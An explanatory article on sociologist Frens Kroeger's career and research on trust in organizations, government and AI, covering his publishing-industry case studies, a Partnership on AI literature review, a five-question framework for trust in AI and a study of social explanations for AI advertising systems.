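# Frens Kroeger: Career and Research on Trust in Organizations and AI

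## Who is Frens Kroeger, and what does he study?

Frens Kroeger is a social scientist who studies how people come to trust organizations and other impersonal systems. Much of his published work concerns business, including publishers and their printers, project teams, and the financial system before the 2008 crisis. More recently, he has worked on trust in AI with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include large technology companies. He also co-wrote, with many others, a 2020 report on how AI developers could make claims that outsiders can check.

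Studying trust in publishing houses is closer to studying trust in AI than it may seem. Hardly anyone who uses an AI system can inspect it, and even fewer of the people it affects can. But they can form a view of the company that built it and of the regulators and auditors who watch that company. They can ask whether the company has kept its word before, and who would find out if it had not. Researchers were studying these questions about organizations long before anyone asked them about AI.

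### Kinds of trust

Trust here means accepting vulnerability to another's actions because one has good but inconclusive reasons to expect them to behave well. People don't need trust if they have nothing to lose or have proof of how the other will act. In *Trusting organizations*, Kroeger (2012) adopts the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann's idea that people who trust set aside the possibility that the other party will behave badly, which makes a complicated future simple enough to act in.

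Suppose a patient is about to have an operation. She has met her surgeon and thinks the surgeon is capable and well-meaning. This is interpersonal trust. She may also trust the hospital, which means relying on people she will never meet, such as those who sterilize the instruments or read her notes overnight. This organizational trust concerns the hospital's aims and values, and whether its roles and routines are good enough to carry them out. Trust in medicine as a whole is system trust, and people trust money in the same way. Most patients never decided to trust medicine but grew up doing so, and they give it little thought.

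Institutional trust differs from these because the term describes what trust rests on. If the patient trusts a surgeon she has never met because a regulator licenses surgeons and can strike them off, her trust has a person as its object and an institution as its ground. Scholars do not keep the vocabulary perfectly tidy. Kroeger (2017), in *FACEWORK*, used "institutional systems" to cover both organizations and wider "expert systems", yet listed institutional, organizational and system trust as separate keywords. (An expert system in this literature is a body of professional knowledge that lay people depend on, such as medicine or law. It has nothing to do with the computer programs of the same name.)

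Kroeger worked hardest to separate organizational trust from system trust. He accepted that trust in an organization is a form of system trust, since an organization is a social system, but he denied that it is only that. Patients choose between hospitals, often based on their reputation for reliability, but do not shop around for an alternative to medicine. He explained the difference with two terms from the scholar Christian Morgner. An organization is "addressable", meaning that people can direct praise and blame at it specifically. This makes trust in it "conditionable". A patient can go to a hospital for something minor, see how the staff treat her, and only then risk something major, but she cannot test medicine as a whole in this way.

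The levels of trust also support one another. A patient who trusts a hospital is less uncertain about an unfamiliar surgeon there. Kroeger described organizational trust as a stepping stone towards trust in a person, with system trust in the background of both. Trust in a surgeon can also lead to trust in the hospital, and much of his theory is about how this happens.

In *The development, escalation and collapse of system trust* (2015), Kroeger described how trust in a system can spiral in two ways. People who already rely on the system come to rely on it too heavily, and more and more people join them. Someone who trusts a friend too much may notice warning signs because the two are close. System trust works at a greater distance and lacks some of those safeguards, so the spiral can look stable until the collapse. Kroeger concluded that trying to do without trust by writing impersonal rules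 may make the system more fragile. The article is a theoretical outline that uses the financial crisis to illustrate the mechanism but does not test it.

### From Cambridge to Coventry

There is little public information about Kroeger's life. REPHRAIN's *Frens Kroeger* (2023), a three-sentence biography from a British research centre on privacy and online harms, describes him as an alumnus of Corpus Christi College, Cambridge, who has taught at universities in the UK, Germany, Switzerland and Japan. It names no universities other than Cambridge and Coventry, gives no dates for his teaching and does not mention a degree. Coventry University's press release *Britain at risk of home-grown terrorism, according to leading trust academic* (2021) gives him the title "Dr" and credits him with more than 15 years of research on trust, which means he had begun by about 2006. His doctoral thesis and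 the university that awarded his doctorate remain untraced.

The best evidence for Kroeger's early academic setting is his 2012 article, which lists him at the Centre for Trust Research at the University of Surrey. He published it online in November 2011, a year before it appeared in print, so he was affiliated with Surrey by then. We don't know how long he had been there or what post he held.

In that article, he thanked the Economic and Social Research Council (Britain's main public funder of social science), Corpus Christi College and the Cambridge Political Economy Society Trust for funding, but did not specify what the money paid for. These acknowledgements suggest an earlier link to Cambridge, possibly through doctoral research, though other arrangements would also fit.

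He also thanked eight people by name for comments on earlier versions. The article uses work on trust by three of them, Christel Lane, Jörg Sydow and Guido Möllering. Lane had written with Reinhard Bachmann on trust between firms, and Sydow had asked whether organizations can trust at all. Kroeger took from Möllering the idea that particular people achieve trust in a particular case, however much it owes to shared rules. The others were Brendan Burchell, Patrick Baert, John Thompson, Anthony Ferner and Olga Tregaskis. The acknowledgments don't show whether any of the eight supervised or employed him.

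Some of these connections lasted, and Burchell became a co-author nine years later. In *How to create trust quickly*, Kroeger, Racko and Burchell (2021) surveyed 172 project managers about "swift trust", the trust that members of a temporary team must form before they have time to get to know one another. They first drew seven possible bases of such trust from earlier research, then used the survey to compare how important each one was. The study is more conventional social science than the 2012 article, with a larger sample and a narrower question.

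Bachmann is Kroeger's clearest link to Surrey. TUHH's *Bachmann, Reinhard* (2023), a profile in Hamburg University of Technology's repository, identifies him as director of Surrey's Centre for Trust Research. He co-edited the handbook that includes Kroeger's chapter *How is trust institutionalised?* (2013), which is about trust that groups sustain over long periods. The two also co-wrote *Trusting Across Boundaries* (Kroeger and Bachmann, 2013), a chapter in a volume on people who represent their organizations to outsiders. Surrey's catalogue files that chapter under its business school, but this may reflect only Bachmann's post, so it doesn't show that Kroeger was still at Surrey in 2013.

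Kroeger moved to Coventry some time after the 2012 article, which gives his affiliation as Surrey on its title page, and by about 2019. Coventry University files *Trusting Technology with Your Life*, a research project he led there, under that year. Coventry's repository holds his articles from 2015 and 2017, but these don't reliably narrow the date because universities commonly add a new colleague's older publications to their catalogues, and the repository also holds the 2012 article.

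The project was also an early step in his turn to technology. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder that seldom pays for sociology, provided £50,000 for a study of trust in autonomous vehicles. Most research on the subject had looked at the driver and the machine. Kroeger planned to interview engineers, businesses, policy makers and members of the general public as well, and to distinguish the things each group might trust or distrust. For example, a person might trust a car to keep its passengers safe but doubt the "ethics" built into it, or rely on safety law while knowing nothing about the engineering. The team then meant to recommend changes to the vehicles, to public communication and to legislation. It followed the principle of "trust only where trust is due", because raising trust in a vehicle that did not deserve it would benefit nobody. The project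 description contains no findings.

At Coventry he worked in the Centre for Trust, Peace and Social Relations. Coventry University gave his rank as assistant professor in an April 2021 press release. REPHRAIN gave the same rank in October 2023, adding that the post was at "Senior Lecturer level", the more traditional British name for the grade. One industry report calls him a professor, a title normally held in Britain by the most senior academics. The discrepancy may simply reflect American usage, in which assistant professors are also addressed as "professor". Neither the 2021 nor the 2023 description indicates that he was promoted.

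The centre has since been renamed the Centre for Peace and Security. Coventry University's older staff page, *CTPSR Staff*, and its newer one, *CPS Staff*, describe the centre in nearly identical words, with more than 90 staff, more than 50 doctoral students, the same six research themes and many of the same people. The new name omits "Trust", but one of the themes is still "Governance, Leadership and Trust", and the centre's main page, Coventry University's *Centre for Peace and Security*, still lists trust among its established strengths. The university gives no date or reason for the change on these pages.

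Kroeger's position in 2026 is unclear. The newer staff list, which was online in July 2026, does not include him among the academic staff or visiting fellows. However, the list is undated, and such lists are often out of date or incomplete. He may have left Coventry, moved to another part of the university, or just been omitted from the page. His last firmly dated Coventry post is the one in the October 2023 biography.

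### Comments on government

Kroeger has applied his ideas about trust to the British state as well as to firms. In 2018 he spoke at the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, and warned that the UK faced a trust crisis of historic proportions. Coventry University's press office reported this three years later, without specifying the occasion or the audience.

The press office referred back to the talk in April 2021 because protests in Bristol against a bill to give the police more power over demonstrations had turned violent. People had also protested in London against the pandemic lockdowns over the previous year. Kroeger saw the violence in Bristol as a symptom of a distrust of politicians that had been building for decades and that the pandemic had exposed.

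His central argument was that governments seeking trust tend to communicate before they act, which produces "short-term trust and long-term distrust". People believe the message at first, but after a while they notice that nothing substantial has followed, and they hold the message against the government. He concluded that politicians should commit themselves to being trustworthy rather than to seeming so. The autonomous-vehicle project rested on the same principle. The mechanism seems plausible, because a promise gives people something to check. But Kroeger did not say how long the short term lasts, or whether a government that acts well but explains itself badly would do any better.

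He also warned that if politicians kept talking about trust without acting on it, Britain might follow the United States, where a crowd had stormed the Capitol that January, into deeper polarization and extremism. He pointed to protests in which opponents of vaccination marched beside right-wing radicals, united only by distrust of the status quo, and he feared the country would split into one camp for the government and one against it, with no common ground. The phrase "home-grown terrorism" appears in the press release's headline and opening sentence, but Kroeger's quoted remarks are milder and refer to radicalization and "extremist behaviour".

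Kroeger suggested two remedies. The government could start immediately by reconsidering the policing bill, because people who feel heard are more likely to trust. Parliament passed the bill the following year. He also suggested revisiting the voting system, reasoning that as long as just over half the population is enough to win a majority, politicians will try to satisfy that half and neglect everyone else.

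The forecast and the case for voting reform are Kroeger's expert opinions, and the press release cites no study, survey or comparison of countries to support them. The forecast also has no date or threshold by which to judge it. The premise about voting is inexact, because a British party can win a majority of seats with well under half the vote, as the Conservatives did in 2019 with about 44 percent. Correcting it supports Kroeger's argument, since a government then has even fewer people to satisfy. The harder claim, that a different voting system would make the rest of the country trust the government more, remains unproved. Evidence for it would have to come from countries that already vote differently, and some of those also have plenty of distrust.

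## How can an organization trust or be trusted?

Kroeger's advice to politicians assumes that people can distrust a government itself, not only the ministers they dislike. In his 2012 article, he worked out how something similar is possible with firms. An outsider can trust an organization, as a patient trusts a hospital. An organization might also trust others, as when a publishing house relies on its printer. This second idea is stranger, because a publishing house has no mind to form expectations with.

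Kroeger thought earlier research had gone wrong in two ways. Some of it treated trust as a trait that some people have more of than others, which leaves out what people learn from one another about whom to trust and how. Other scholars listed conditions that favor trust, such as similarity among a group's members, and assumed that trust would follow more or less automatically. Kroeger wanted an account that included both rules and people, and he built it on the work of the sociologists Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann, who had explained in the 1960s how private habits become institutions.

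### How trust passes from a person to an organization

Kroeger adapted his definition of organizational trust from the trust scholar Bernd Lahno. In his definition, someone who trusts an organization becomes vulnerable to people whose actions it guides. The person does so based on what they know about how the organization regularly behaves and the incentives and norms it sets.

These grounds are impersonal because they concern rules and roles. But people can still test an organization as they would a person, so Kroeger placed organizational trust between interpersonal and system trust.

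Outsiders seldom see the rules, though; they meet a receptionist, a surgeon or a sales manager. In 1990 the sociologist Anthony Giddens called what such representatives do "facework" and used "access points" for the places where outsiders encounter an organization or expert system. Kroeger complained that virtually every study of organizational trust cited this passage but hardly anyone had analyzed it. Scholars agreed that a good representative's qualities somehow carry over to the organization, but did not explain how.

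Kroeger's answer depends on whether an outsider attributes a representative's conduct to the person or to the organization. For example, a printer's sales manager might warn a publisher early that a job will be late and propose a remedy. If the publisher attributes this to the manager's own decency, its trust in the manager grows but doesn't extend to the firm. If the publisher concludes that this is how the firm treats its customers, it trusts the manager as the holder of a role and has some reason to trust whoever holds the role next.

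Representatives earn much of outsiders' trust through conduct that their job descriptions don't mention. Kroeger compared the conduct that an organization prescribes to the "compulsory figures" of a skating competition, and whatever the representative adds to the "free skate". A representative who only follows procedure gives outsiders little sign of commitment to them. Outsiders often can't tell prescribed conduct from what the representative adds, so they may credit the firm for generosity that was entirely its employee's own. They may also blame the firm for a poor representative. He can damage it even if they think him untypical, because they may wonder why it gave such a person an important job.

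The organization can also learn from what its representatives improvise. If something works, colleagues may copy it until it becomes part of how the organization deals with everyone.

Kroeger returned to facework in 2017, partly because scholars had been confusing Giddens's use of the term with Erving Goffman's. Goffman, a sociologist, had used it in 1955 for the ways people protect their own and each other's dignity in an encounter. A hospital receptionist who smooths over a patient's embarrassing mistake is doing facework in Goffman's sense, but she is doing it in Giddens's sense only if the patient comes away thinking better of the hospital. Kroeger gave the concept a formal definition and developed it using Giddens's theory of structuration, which holds that rules shape what people do and that people maintain or change the rules by acting on them.

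The most detailed application of the 2017 theory comes from Australian health research. Topp, Tully and colleagues (2022), in *Building patient trust in health systems*, summarize it as three conditions under which trust in a person can become trust in a system:

- Structural coherence concerns the rules themselves. They should embody values such as honesty, use language that outsiders can follow, and limit the power of staff while leaving them enough discretion to help.
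- Representational coherence concerns the staff. They should visibly work within the rules, take the system's trustworthiness for granted in the way they behave, and do more than their job description demands.
- Situational coherence concerns the encounter, which should feel normal and make sense to the person who has come for help.

The researchers used this scheme in a study of Queensland's public health service, drawing on 82 interviews, 52 of them with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Health Workers. Only Indigenous people may hold this job, and the service implicitly expects them to win over Indigenous patients, many of whom distrust government after a long history of racist policies. The health workers saw building personal trust as central to their job and succeeded in building it, but features of the health system kept that trust from spreading to the system as a whole.

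This fits Kroeger's theory, which implies that good facework can't make up for bad rules. It is a weak test, however, because the researchers used the theory to interpret the interviews, and most interviewees were health workers, who know about patients' trust only second-hand. A failure of trust to transfer also isn't always a loss, since a patient who trusts the health worker but not the clinic may have judged both correctly.

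### When trust stays with the person

Kroeger's own evidence in 2012 came from British book publishing. He drew on 21 interviews, each lasting one to two and a half hours, with senior executives at some of the major UK trade publishers (those that sell to general readers) and with some of their outside partners. He meant the interviews only to establish the basic validity of his ideas.

In one of his two main cases, facework fails to benefit the firm. Editors are boundary spanners, people who represent an organization to outsiders, and their success often depends on close relationships with one or more bestselling authors. These authors may trust the editor but have little trust in the publishing house. Kroeger reported that it was not uncommon for authors to follow when a rival poached their editor.

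An editor's hold over authors also brings influence over colleagues, because a publisher that offends the editor may lose the authors' books. Senior executives confirmed that this influence was great and said it existed whether or not the editor had cultivated it on purpose. It gives editors a reason to keep the authors' trust for themselves, which they can do by presenting themselves as detached from the firm or unlike the rest of it. Kroeger considered such power likely to be illegitimate where an editor pursues it at the firm's expense, though he added that this did not settle whether it was immoral.

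One advantage of the case as evidence is that an outsider could count the authors who change publishers. Kroeger did not count them, or report how many editors moved or how many authors stayed behind. An author may also follow an editor for a bigger advance as well as out of trust.

A firm that sees the danger has no easy remedy. According to the 2012 article, "no off-the-shelf solutions exist". The firm can limit the editor's freedom to make decisions, but authors value the editor's promises partly because of that freedom. Suspicion may also alienate a loyal editor, who then stops making the extra efforts that no contract can compel. The editor has a problem too, because authors want to see some independence from the firm while doubtful colleagues want proof of loyalty to it. Behaving differently with each group won't help much, because both may be looking at the same business decision,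 such as how hard the editor bargained over a contract. Kroeger and Bachmann examined this conflict between trust outside the firm and suspicion within it further in their 2013 chapter, again using data from UK book publishing.

Power can compete with trust or support it. Bachmann and Kroeger argued in *Trust, power or money* that the outcome depends on whether the power and the trust are personal or institutional. Two managers who have dealt with each other face to face for years will eventually have to choose between them. If one asks for flexibility over a delivery date and the other threatens to enforce the contract, the relationship will suffer. When two strangers do business, commercial law has power over both of them, which makes each more predictable to the other and gives the weaker party a reason to trust the stronger.

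They applied the same reasoning to money. A retailer that uses its reserves to sell below cost until its competitors fail will destroy trust in its market, whereas the shared capital of a joint venture can help rivals trust each other. The argument is theoretical and deals with power between business partners. The editor's power is over colleagues, so it can grow along with the author's trust.

The theory behind that paper came from Luhmann, who thought of money and power as "media" that simplify communication. A buyer can act on a price, for example, without discussing the seller's motives. Bachmann and Kroeger proposed that trust is another such medium. In *Unlocking the treasure trove*, written for the fiftieth anniversary of Luhmann's book on trust, Kroeger (2019) made the general case for borrowing from Luhmann without accepting all of his systems theory. He covered five themes: why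 trust matters, how interpersonal trust differs from system trust, how trust relates to distrust, what makes trust a social phenomenon, and how trust relates to power. On each, he found that researchers had widely adopted some of Luhmann's ideas, not always with acknowledgment, and left others largely unused.

### How trust outlasts the people who began it

The other half of the 2012 article covers how trust could belong to an organization. Kroeger answers with a sequence of steps, which a publisher's dealings with a printer can illustrate.

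At first, two people find an arrangement that works. For example, the printer squeezes in an urgent job and the publisher's production manager pays early. They do it again because repeating a solution takes less effort than inventing one, and it becomes a habit. Each then notices the pattern and expects the other to keep to it, and the printer becomes a "trusted supplier", a role with duties attached. Finally, someone new joins the publisher and learns the arrangement as a fact about the firm. Following Berger and Luckmann, Kroeger held that the institution is complete only at this point, when people who had no part in making it take it as given.

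Some newcomers learn the practice by shadowing the person they are replacing. More often, it has already spread among colleagues, who teach it along with the formal duties of the job.

Kroeger described what they pass on as a fairly loose set of templates that help people both to recognize signs of trust in others and to produce their own. Most of his interviewees, for instance, spoke of learning a partner's "style", which meant taste in editorial work and ways of working in a department such as production. Everyone is expected to learn a partner's style, but doing so means something different with each partner. Kroeger thought this looseness essential, because people would not be persuaded by a formula that anyone could recite. The templates also cover the use of money, and his interviewees rated payment in advance highly as an expression of trust.

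His best example is a publisher's relationship with its chief printers. The publisher's production director told him that the relationship had developed over the past sixty to seventy years, starting soon after the Second World War. Three other interviewees confirmed this, including the printing company's former sales director. Nobody had worked at either firm for that long, yet the interviewees said that the trust had grown over the years and regarded the trust between the present staff as a product of that history.

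The printer's account is useful corroboration, but the interviews are weak evidence about the early decades. Kroeger says that none of the interviewees had been there throughout, so their agreement may show only that the two firms tell the same story about themselves. A publisher may also stay with a printer for decades because the work is good or because switching would be expensive. One interviewee attributed the long life of their organization's trust culture to its habit of hiring a particular kind of person. If that is right, some of the continuity comes from selecting people who would have behaved that way anyway, and less from teaching them.

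Twenty-one interviews in one industry can support the claim that senior people in British publishing recognize this pattern, and that at least one long relationship seems to fit it. They can't show how common the pattern is, or separate the effect of inherited rules from that of good printing. To do that, researchers would want payment terms and dispute records covering several decades, as well as some relationships that ended when a particular person retired. Kroeger acknowledged part of this, writing that he had chosen to study stable trust and that a single grave breach might still end a long history of it.

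In the two publishing cases, trust in a printer survived a complete change of staff, while trust in an editor left with the editor. Kroeger did not set out to explain the difference, but a note in the article suggests a reason. Editors and authors share an understanding of the creative process that nobody can fully write down, which makes it much harder to hand to a successor than an arrangement about schedules and payment.

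Once trust has become a practice of the firm, people can fight over it. Publishers had more recently set up central departments for sales, production and personnel. Some managers in these departments wanted to replace reliance on personal relationships with a more formal, "professional" approach. They trained newcomers rigorously in it and pushed back against what one production director called "cultural resistance". Others told Kroeger that trust could not be formalized, and that this belief was central to how they saw themselves as editors and publishers. Kroeger saw the dispute over method as a struggle over who controls trust.

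He also warned that an arrangement that gives somebody influence because of one valuable relationship may continue after that relationship has ended. By then people take it for granted, and few will want to attack something everyone thinks of as trust. Kroeger took this idea partly from the political theorist Steven Lukes, who argued that power is most effective when people accept their place because they can imagine no alternative.

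In his 2013 chapter on collective trust, Kroeger extended the account to how institutionalized trust emerges, persists and changes. He concluded that it can take on the "life of its own" typical of institutions.

Temporary project teams are at the opposite extreme because their members have no shared history. Kroeger and colleagues surveyed project managers to test seven possible bases of swift trust, and the two that stood out were clear roles and the expectation of working together again. Clear roles were most closely linked to trust in teammates' ability, while the prospect of future work was most closely linked to trust in their benevolence. A person's reputation mattered only for trust in ability. Professional certificates and memberships made no measurable difference once the researchers allowed for the other factors. With background factors included, the statistical models accounted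 for between 50 and 59 percent of the variation in trust.

Efforts to build trust once the team had met also did little. Members who acted as if they already trusted one another gained no measurable benefit, and managers who looked for signs of trustworthiness tended to report less trust. Looking may not have reduced their trust, since people may look harder when they already have doubts. The finding fits poorly with the 2012 article, which strongly emphasized individual effort. The accepted manuscript lists a 2012 work by "Author A" among those that would have predicted the opposite. The name is apparently a placeholder left over from anonymous review, and the work is probably Kroeger's own.

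The two can be reconciled, because a publisher and a printer have years to notice each other's efforts, while a project team may have only weeks. The survey also has weaknesses. It asked managers to recall the early stages of a finished project, so a good outcome may have affected how they remembered both the roles and the trust. The researchers acknowledged that a survey taken at one moment can't rule out hidden causes, and that they had measured the two active strategies with only one question each.

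### Can an organization do the trusting?

Some scholars think it is a mistake to say that an organization can trust or be trusted. One, quoted in *How Organizational Is Interorganizational Trust?* (Schilke and Lumineau, 2023), wrote that "trust can only be granted by individuals". On this view, an organization is a setting in which people trust or distrust each other. Others reply that organizations have properties of their own, which remain when their members leave.

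In the abstract of his 2012 article, Kroeger described the organization as a distinct entity "that can be both trusted and trusting", but in the conclusion he called the matter "a largely semantic question" that depends on how one defines trust. If trust is something people can observe in conduct, then a publisher that routinely pays its printer in advance trusts the printer, regardless of how its accountants feel, whereas if trust is a state of mind, only individuals such as the accountants can trust the printer.

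That is a fair answer to the question about words, but Kroeger also claimed that trust between organizations has dynamics that "cannot be reduced to individual behaviors", and a definition can't settle whether he is right. A skeptic could accept the whole history of the publisher and its printer and still disagree, arguing that each new production manager heard good reports of the printer, found them to be true, and came to trust it in the ordinary way.

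The two accounts differ over a manager who has not yet dealt with the printer or who is cautious by temperament. If she pays in advance because that is what the firm does, the firm's history explains something her own reasons do not. Kroeger's article describes how this could happen but reports no case that isolates it.

Schilke and Lumineau treat an organization's ability to trust or be trusted as a matter of degree. Their central term, "organizational actorhood", means how far people perceive an organization as a self-governing entity that is more than its individual members. They expect most real cases to fall between high and low actorhood. They name three influences on how far an organization can trust: the strength of its identity, its formal structures, and how centralized its dealings with outsiders are. For example, a religious sect may tell its members how far to trust other people,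 while a large membership association for retired people has little influence over this. An organization is more likely to be the real object of trust when outsiders perceive it as a single unit.

In Kroeger's material, the printer's long relationship with the publisher would lie towards the organizational end of the scale, and the authors' loyalty to their editor towards the individual end. The framework helps here because neither example has to represent all trust between organizations. However, its propositions have not yet been tested.

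Schilke and Lumineau cite Kroeger's 2013 chapter to support the point that placing trust depends on social rules. On their scale, unlike in his theory, the more an organization determines, the less its members determine. Kroeger thought that an organization's rules inspire trust only when someone carries them out in his or her own way. The two positions are partly compatible, because Schilke and Lumineau separate who trusts or is trusted from how much trust there is. If a firm scripted every word its staff spoke, outsiders might clearly be judging the firm rather than its staff, and still trust it very little.

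## How did Kroeger come to work on trust in AI, and what did that work find?

In Kroeger's theory of organizational trust, the conduct of employees such as a sales manager or receptionist can give outsiders a reason to trust a firm. Most people who use an AI system never meet anyone from the company that built it. Much of his work on AI examines what else they could base their trust on.

### The Partnership on AI's expert group

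Kroeger's documented path to work on trust in AI starts with a group that the Partnership on AI convened to study how people and AI systems work together. The group had about 30 members from technology companies, universities and civil society, and first met in person in November 2018. Ten months later, the Partnership on AI published *Human-AI Collaboration* (2019), a review of research on trust that lists Kroeger as one of nine evaluators. The others included Bran Knowles of Lancaster University, John Richards of IBM, and people from the BBC, Sony and the American Psychological Association.

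Three of the nine, Knowles, Richards and Kroeger, went on to write *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (2022), in which they thank the Partnership for convening the group "from which this collaboration sprang". No public source shows who invited Kroeger to the group, or why. He was also studying autonomous vehicles at Coventry by about 2019, but no document connects the two projects.

For the 2019 review, members of the group submitted texts they thought relevant, and the group removed any text that at least two members independently objected to. This left 78 texts, most of them academic. Two people then gave each text a main and a secondary theme, choosing from four: what trust is, how to increase it, what people trust, and what changes when they trust. They agreed on 69 percent of the texts when a match on either theme counted, but on only 48 percent when the main themes had to match. Two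 people choosing at random among four themes would agree about a quarter of the time, so the labels are only a rough guide to the collection.

The Partnership published seven insights from the exercise as a group, and the review does not attribute any of them to a particular member.

One finding is that distrust can be useful. Most of the texts assumed that more trust in AI is better. The group agreed that cancer-detection software helps nobody if doctors and patients ignore it, but gave the counterexample of malware that imitates the way a target's closest friends write. The group proposed the more modest aim of helping people work out which systems to trust for their own purposes.

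The group also pointed out that people often use technology they don't trust. In many of the texts, the argument for building trust was that people would otherwise refuse to adopt AI, but Partnership on AI called this link between trust and adoption "tenuous at best". An employee may have to use a system her firm has installed whatever she thinks of it, so growing use of a product doesn't prove that customers trust it.

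The third finding, that researchers had neglected institutional trust, is the closest to Kroeger's earlier work. Few everyday users know enough to judge an AI system, so the group thought users might rely on a general feeling about the institutions around it. The evidence for this neglect is limited because the group's members chose the texts, and some of the gap may reflect their selection. They noticed that the collection leaned towards explainability, the effort to make an AI system's workings or outputs understandable, and decided to add social science writing on trust to correct this.

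### Five questions about trust

Knowles, Richards and Kroeger had assigned the themes in the bibliography, and doing so convinced them that researchers were using "trust" to mean several different things. For the 2022 paper, they reread the texts and drew categories from them, then coded each text against those categories and looked for anything that did not fit. This produced five questions with three answers to each, which the table sets out. Its columns are three common patterns they found in the literature.

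| | Better decisions | Wider uptake | Less harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who trusts? | Users | Subjects | Controllers |
| In what? | The technology | An organization | Structures, such as laws and oversight |
| On what basis? | Understanding | Social dealings | Feeling |
| With what goal? | Maintaining trust | Gaining trust | Restoring trust |
| To what benefit? | Relying on AI when it is right | Adoption and other practical gains | Trust as a good in itself |
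| Usual means | Transparency | Fairness | Accountability |

If a hospital buys software that analyzes scans, the radiologist who consults it is a user. The patient is a subject because the software affects her, though she does not operate it and may not know it exists. The controllers are the firm that developed the software, the managers who bought it, and any auditor or regulator who checks it.

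The three groups go wrong in different ways. Users sometimes defer to a machine when in doubt, but may also stop using it after a mistake they would have forgiven in a colleague. Subjects usually can't opt out of the system, because they never chose it. Controllers apply formal criteria, which may not match what everyone else cares about. For example, a system can pass a statistical test of fairness and still seem unfair to patients.

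People also differ in what they trust. Trust in the technology may concern how well it performs, how it works or what it is for. A patient could accept that the software is accurate but object to its use in deciding who waits longest. She might instead trust the hospital, or the laws and sanctions that constrain both the hospital and the developer. Knowles and colleagues treat these laws and sanctions as things people can trust, as well as reasons to trust something else.

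Some people trust a system because they understand it, and others because of their dealings with those who build or run it. Feelings, such as a sense of being cared for or betrayed, may matter more when people have little evidence. Whether the goal is to gain trust or restore it also matters, because restoring it is harder. Someone who actively distrusts a system tends to avoid it, and so misses the experiences that might have changed her mind.

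The answers about trust's benefits differ most in what they imply about distrust. If trust matters because it leads people to adopt AI, distrust is an obstacle. If it matters because it helps people rely on AI when the AI is right, distrust of a bad system is a good outcome. Those who value trust for itself, because it lets people live together and feel secure, can also accept some distrust. It signals that something important is at stake and may push developers to improve.

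Any answer can in principle go with any other, which gives 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 possible combinations, though researchers have not found 243 separate schools of thought. A single paper often covers several combinations, and the framework leaves out many distinctions, such as those between expert and novice users or developers and regulators.

In the first of the three patterns, the radiologist needs to know enough about the software's limits to decide when to follow it, and transparency helps her do this. In the second, an organization that uses AI in its services tries to win over the people it affects, commonly by showing that it takes fairness seriously. In the third, public distrust of AI is widespread, and accountability is meant to make AI safe enough for people to feel comfortable living with it.

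This last pattern is the least tidy because it treats controllers as the ones who trust, while the people who are supposed to end up feeling safe are mostly subjects. The framework's third column combines two separate things, a regulator's confidence in a system and the public's confidence in the regulator.

### What the conference papers showed

The researchers then applied the framework to a second sample, from a leading conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They searched the proceedings from 2018 to 2021 for papers that discussed trust in connection with AI and found 57, or 24.3 percent of the total. These papers produced no new categories, which gives the framework mild support, though researchers who code papers using existing categories are likely to find those categories.

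Papers on transparency mostly followed the first pattern, but they aimed to gain trust more often than to maintain it. The authors had expected the reverse, because people tend to want an explanation when a system they already use does something odd. Papers on accountability hardly followed the expected pattern. They paid little attention to regulators or structures, although accountability seems to depend on both.

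In 10 of the 23 fairness papers, the object of trust was the technology itself. This is puzzling because fairness research is largely about subjects, the people a system acts on, and Knowles and colleagues doubt that subjects can sensibly trust or distrust the technology. Subjects mostly can't judge it, and often they can't even ask whether to trust it because the system acts on them without their knowledge.

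A rejected job applicant, for example, may not know that software ranked her. If she finds out, she can learn almost nothing from her own rejection about whether the software is fair, since she would need to compare its treatment of many applicants. She could more reasonably trust that some capable body has checked it, much as people rely on the licensing of surgeons. But she would then have to trust whoever did the checking, a problem that also arises for the 2020 report on verifiable claims.

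The argument is persuasive, but the ten papers were not necessarily all mistaken. The authors acknowledge that some were about the trust of users or controllers, who are better placed to examine a system.

All these results also depend on judgment. Most researchers do not state whose trust they mean or what it is based on, so Knowles and colleagues had to infer the codes. They report no test of whether a second set of readers would have made the same inferences, and the 48 percent agreement on a simpler task in 2019 gives some reason to doubt it. The first sample reflected the choices of invited experts, and the second came from one conference. When the accountability papers did not fit, Knowles and colleagues mainly asked what those papers had overlooked. An equally good explanation is that the third pattern describes that literature badly.

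The paper seems never to have gone beyond a preprint. Lancaster University's *Items where Author is "Kroeger, Frens"*, a repository listing from July 2025, marks it "Unpublished". The framework could still be right, and its authors asked readers to judge it by whether it is useful. It is a good checklist for anyone about to write that the public does or doesn't trust AI, but the paper's percentages deserve less weight than the framework.

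### Explanations for people who are not engineers

By 2022 Kroeger was arguing that explainability research had been aimed at the wrong audience. In an interview for *The future of trust in artificial intelligence* (2022), a report by the British technology company Kainos, he said that a technical explanation "doesn't make sense to a vast majority of the people out there" because they are not experts. He asked, "can we try and devise social explanations?", meaning explanations of the institutions around an AI system. He said these might also make the values of the companies behind the system "a bit more tangible".

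He had a chance to test the idea at REPHRAIN, the research centre on privacy and online harms, which lists him among its principal investigators. His project there was SOXAI, short for the social explainability of AI. In *Social Explainability for trustworthy AI*, Slocombe and Kroeger proposed to develop explanations that would seem "normal" to people in their everyday lives and help them form appropriate trust.

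*Social Explainability of AI*, a paper from the project by Kroeger, Slocombe and colleagues, is undated but cites work from as late as 2022. The research began with four workshops, in which they asked 24 people what they would like to know about the AI systems they encountered. Besides how well a system worked, the participants wanted to know what data it collected, how well it protected that data, and who controlled it.

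The researchers then showed 350 people in the UK online advertisements, each with an explanation of why an AI system had supposedly chosen it. The technical explanation gave percentages for the factors involved, such as 20 percent for search history. The social explanations took three forms: a statement that the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, had certified the system; a promise to keep the data for only 24 hours; or a statement that the company valued privacy and would not pass the data on. Some of these also added a little technical information by mentioning an earlier search, such as one for carpentry tools. After each advertisement, participants rated from 0 to 5 their confidence in the system and how much they liked using it for decisions.

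The average score was only 2.32. No type of explanation was significantly better overall, but the effect depended strongly on how participants rated their own digital skills. Technical explanations produced the most trust among those who rated their skills as excellent and the least among those who rated them as satisfactory. Scores for social explanations varied less across the groups. Adding the line about an earlier search raised trust somewhat further, even among those who rated their skills lowest.

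Kroeger and colleagues concluded that a mixture of social and technical explanations might work best, with users choosing how much technical detail they get. This is more cautious than his suggestion in the interview that social explanations might replace technical ones. The bare declaration of values, the closest the study came to making a company's values tangible, earned significantly less trust than the promise about data storage, although that promise also came with the line about searches.

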